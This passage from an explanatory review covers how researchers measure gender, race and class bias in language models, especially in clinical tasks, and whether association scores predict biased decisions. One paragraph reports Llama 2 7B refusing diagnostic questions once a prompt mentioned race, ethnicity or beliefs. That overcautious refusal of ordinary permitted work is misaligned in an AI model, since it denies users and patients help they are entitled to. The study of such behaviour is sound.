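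These gaps do not show that the associations caused the errors. The women may have had more complicated combinations of illnesses, and the study took its correct answers from billing codes, which can be wrong. The study tested associations for HIV, addiction and mental illness but had no prediction tasks for them, so it can't connect associations to prediction errors for these conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove gender information by training the model so that a second program could not detect gender from its representations. The number of significant recall gaps fell from 13 to 9, but the number of gaps in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the model correctly clears, stayed at 20. The remaining gaps may have other causes, but a new program could still recover the patient's gender, so the removal was also incomplete.

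### Gender that a model infers

A model may guess a patient's gender even when the prompt doesn't state it. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, using 958 patient records from a French hospital. They reduced each record to social details, such as job, marital status and smoking, and gave every job title in both its masculine and feminine forms. Nine models then guessed each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain.

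Most of the models linked manual workers with men, and clerical and service employees with women. Several also linked smoking and drinking with men. Five of nine human volunteers relied on similar clues, while the other four mostly gave neutral answers.

The study's bias score is the square root of the average squared distance from 4, the middle of the scale, with a plus or minus sign for the overall direction. A model that guessed every patient's gender correctly and with full confidence would always be 3 points from the middle, so it would get a 3, the most biased score possible. The score therefore measures how readily a model guesses, not whether its guesses go beyond the evidence.

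Ngo and colleagues did not test whether the guesses affect medical decisions. They do give one example of a model suggesting menstrual problems for a patient the prompt described as male. An error like that could harm a patient, but the study doesn't show how often it happens or whether social details cause it.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of gender in the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct. Each layer of a language model produces numbers for each token, called activations. The team used activation patching, which means copying activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

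Researchers asked a language model to describe patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% of real patients. They then gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the activations for "Male" from a middle layer. When they inserted these activations at double strength or more at the end of the disease's name, the model described every patient as a man. The intervention barely affected the quality of the text.

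Activations from "prostate" in "prostate cancer" made the model describe the patients as men, just as activations from the word "Male" did. Amplified to five times their normal strength, the "prostate" activations also changed "she" to a male pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs, such as one about why a nurse lost her job. Activations from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised women's share of colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without amplification.

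In this model, the correct medical link between prostate cancer and men and the stereotype about nurses seem to draw on a similar internal representation of gender. Erasing that representation to remove the stereotype could also damage the model's medical knowledge. But most of the experiments amplified the activations, so they show that strong amplification can change the output, but not that the model normally produces its output this way. The representation of race was harder to alter and seemed to be spread over more of the model.

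The team also used patching to swap the patient's group without changing the wording of the prompt. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations than with male ones, and 8.25 points more often with activations for "Black" than for "White". When the prompt named the group, the gaps were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 points for race.

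Depression is more common in women, so a small gender gap may be justified if the summary leaves the risk uncertain, but the study does not establish how large that gap should be. The results also come from a single model, and the racial gap varied considerably across four wordings of the question.

### Do association scores predict behaviour?

If association scores predicted unequal treatment, analysts could use them as an early warning that takes little work. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this with word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They increased or reduced the bias in the embeddings and measured the result with WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. They then used the embeddings in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared the programs' accuracy between groups.

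No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. For pronouns, WEAT correlated moderately with unequal accuracy with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText. For hate speech, there was no consistent relationship in English or Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT useful for describing human writing, but advise against using it to measure a model's bias.

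Part of the mismatch came from the choice of word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Even when embeddings had a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program's F-score differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

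*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that how well an association measure predicts biased behaviour also depends on the test data. One measure correlated strongly with biased behaviour when both came from the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation when the researchers calculated it on different text. Association scores therefore seem most useful when they closely match the decision the model has to make. If "farmer" is far from "she" in an embedding, a program may well fail to link "she" to a farmer, but there is less reason to expect an effect on hate speech detection.

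Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked the same question about text generation. They gave seven models three artificial tests, one of which compared the probabilities of male and female words after "accountant is". The models also wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to do a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. The team scored both the test results and the writing on distance from an even gender split, overall lean towards men, and agreement with job stereotypes.

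Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model looked least biased on all three artificial tests. But it was least biased in only two of the nine comparisons based on realistic writing, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories did not necessarily do well on user profiles. Seven models are too few to rule out a weaker relationship.

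None of these tasks involves choosing between people. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested such choices in eight recent models, using Chilean surnames that suggest an upper-class or an ordinary background. To measure the association, the study had each model divide 100 points among possible universities or schools by prestige, given only a surname. To measure decisions, it had the models score 192 invented profiles of job applicants, students, researchers and people seeking legal aid, changing only the name. These are the results for four of the models:

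| Model | Extra points for high status, elite minus common surnames | Difference in decision score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |

The models with the strongest associations showed almost no difference in their decisions, and the largest difference in favour of elite names came from a model with a weak association. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two was 0.20, not statistically significant. For five of the models, the study could rule out an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction.

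This is good evidence that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions, but weaker evidence that associations never matter. Most of the decision differences were so close to zero that the association scores had little to predict. The profiles also gave the models enough evidence to decide without relying on a surname. A stereotype might have more influence when a doctor's note is vague. The surnames here signal social class, so the result may not apply to gender. Abdullah X cites earlier audits in which changing applicants' names did affect models' hiring and salary recommendations.

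### What a swap can miss

Swapping one group's name for another in a prompt will not reveal a model that treats both groups badly. Zahraei and Shakeri (2024), in *Detecting Bias and Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, asked models which of two patients was more likely to have a disease, given their symptoms. Llama 2 7B was right 36.5% of the time when the prompt gave only the symptoms. Its accuracy fell to 10.9% when the prompt also mentioned race or ethnicity, and to 1.0% when it mentioned political or religious beliefs, largely because the model refused to answer. If a model refuses to answer about both Scottish and Pakistani patients, swapping the two words makes no difference, and the problem shows up only in a comparison with a prompt that names no group.

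In a milder case from the surname study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with an elite surname 2.7 points lower than the same profiles without a name, and those with a common surname 3.3 points lower. Swapping one kind of surname for the other would show a difference of only about half a point.

Swaps can also leave other clues to the group in place. A note about "a woman" may mention her husband, her job and her earlier pregnancies, so changing only that word can make the note contradict itself. Ahsan and colleagues cite research showing that models can detect a patient's race from clinical notes even after researchers remove every explicit mention of it. If a model relies on such clues, its output may barely change when the group term does, and the swap would understate the group's influence.

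Some outputs, such as invented patient cases, involve no decision about a particular person. A model that makes every lupus patient it invents a woman could still recommend the right blood test for a real man with symptoms.

A swap that compares only decisions also misses demeaning language. Suppose a model recommends the same painkiller for a man and a woman with broken arms, but describes the man as "in severe pain" and the woman as "hysterical". The measured effect is zero, but the description is a representational harm and could influence the next doctor who reads it. To find this harm, someone has to examine the wording of the answers as well as the recommendations.
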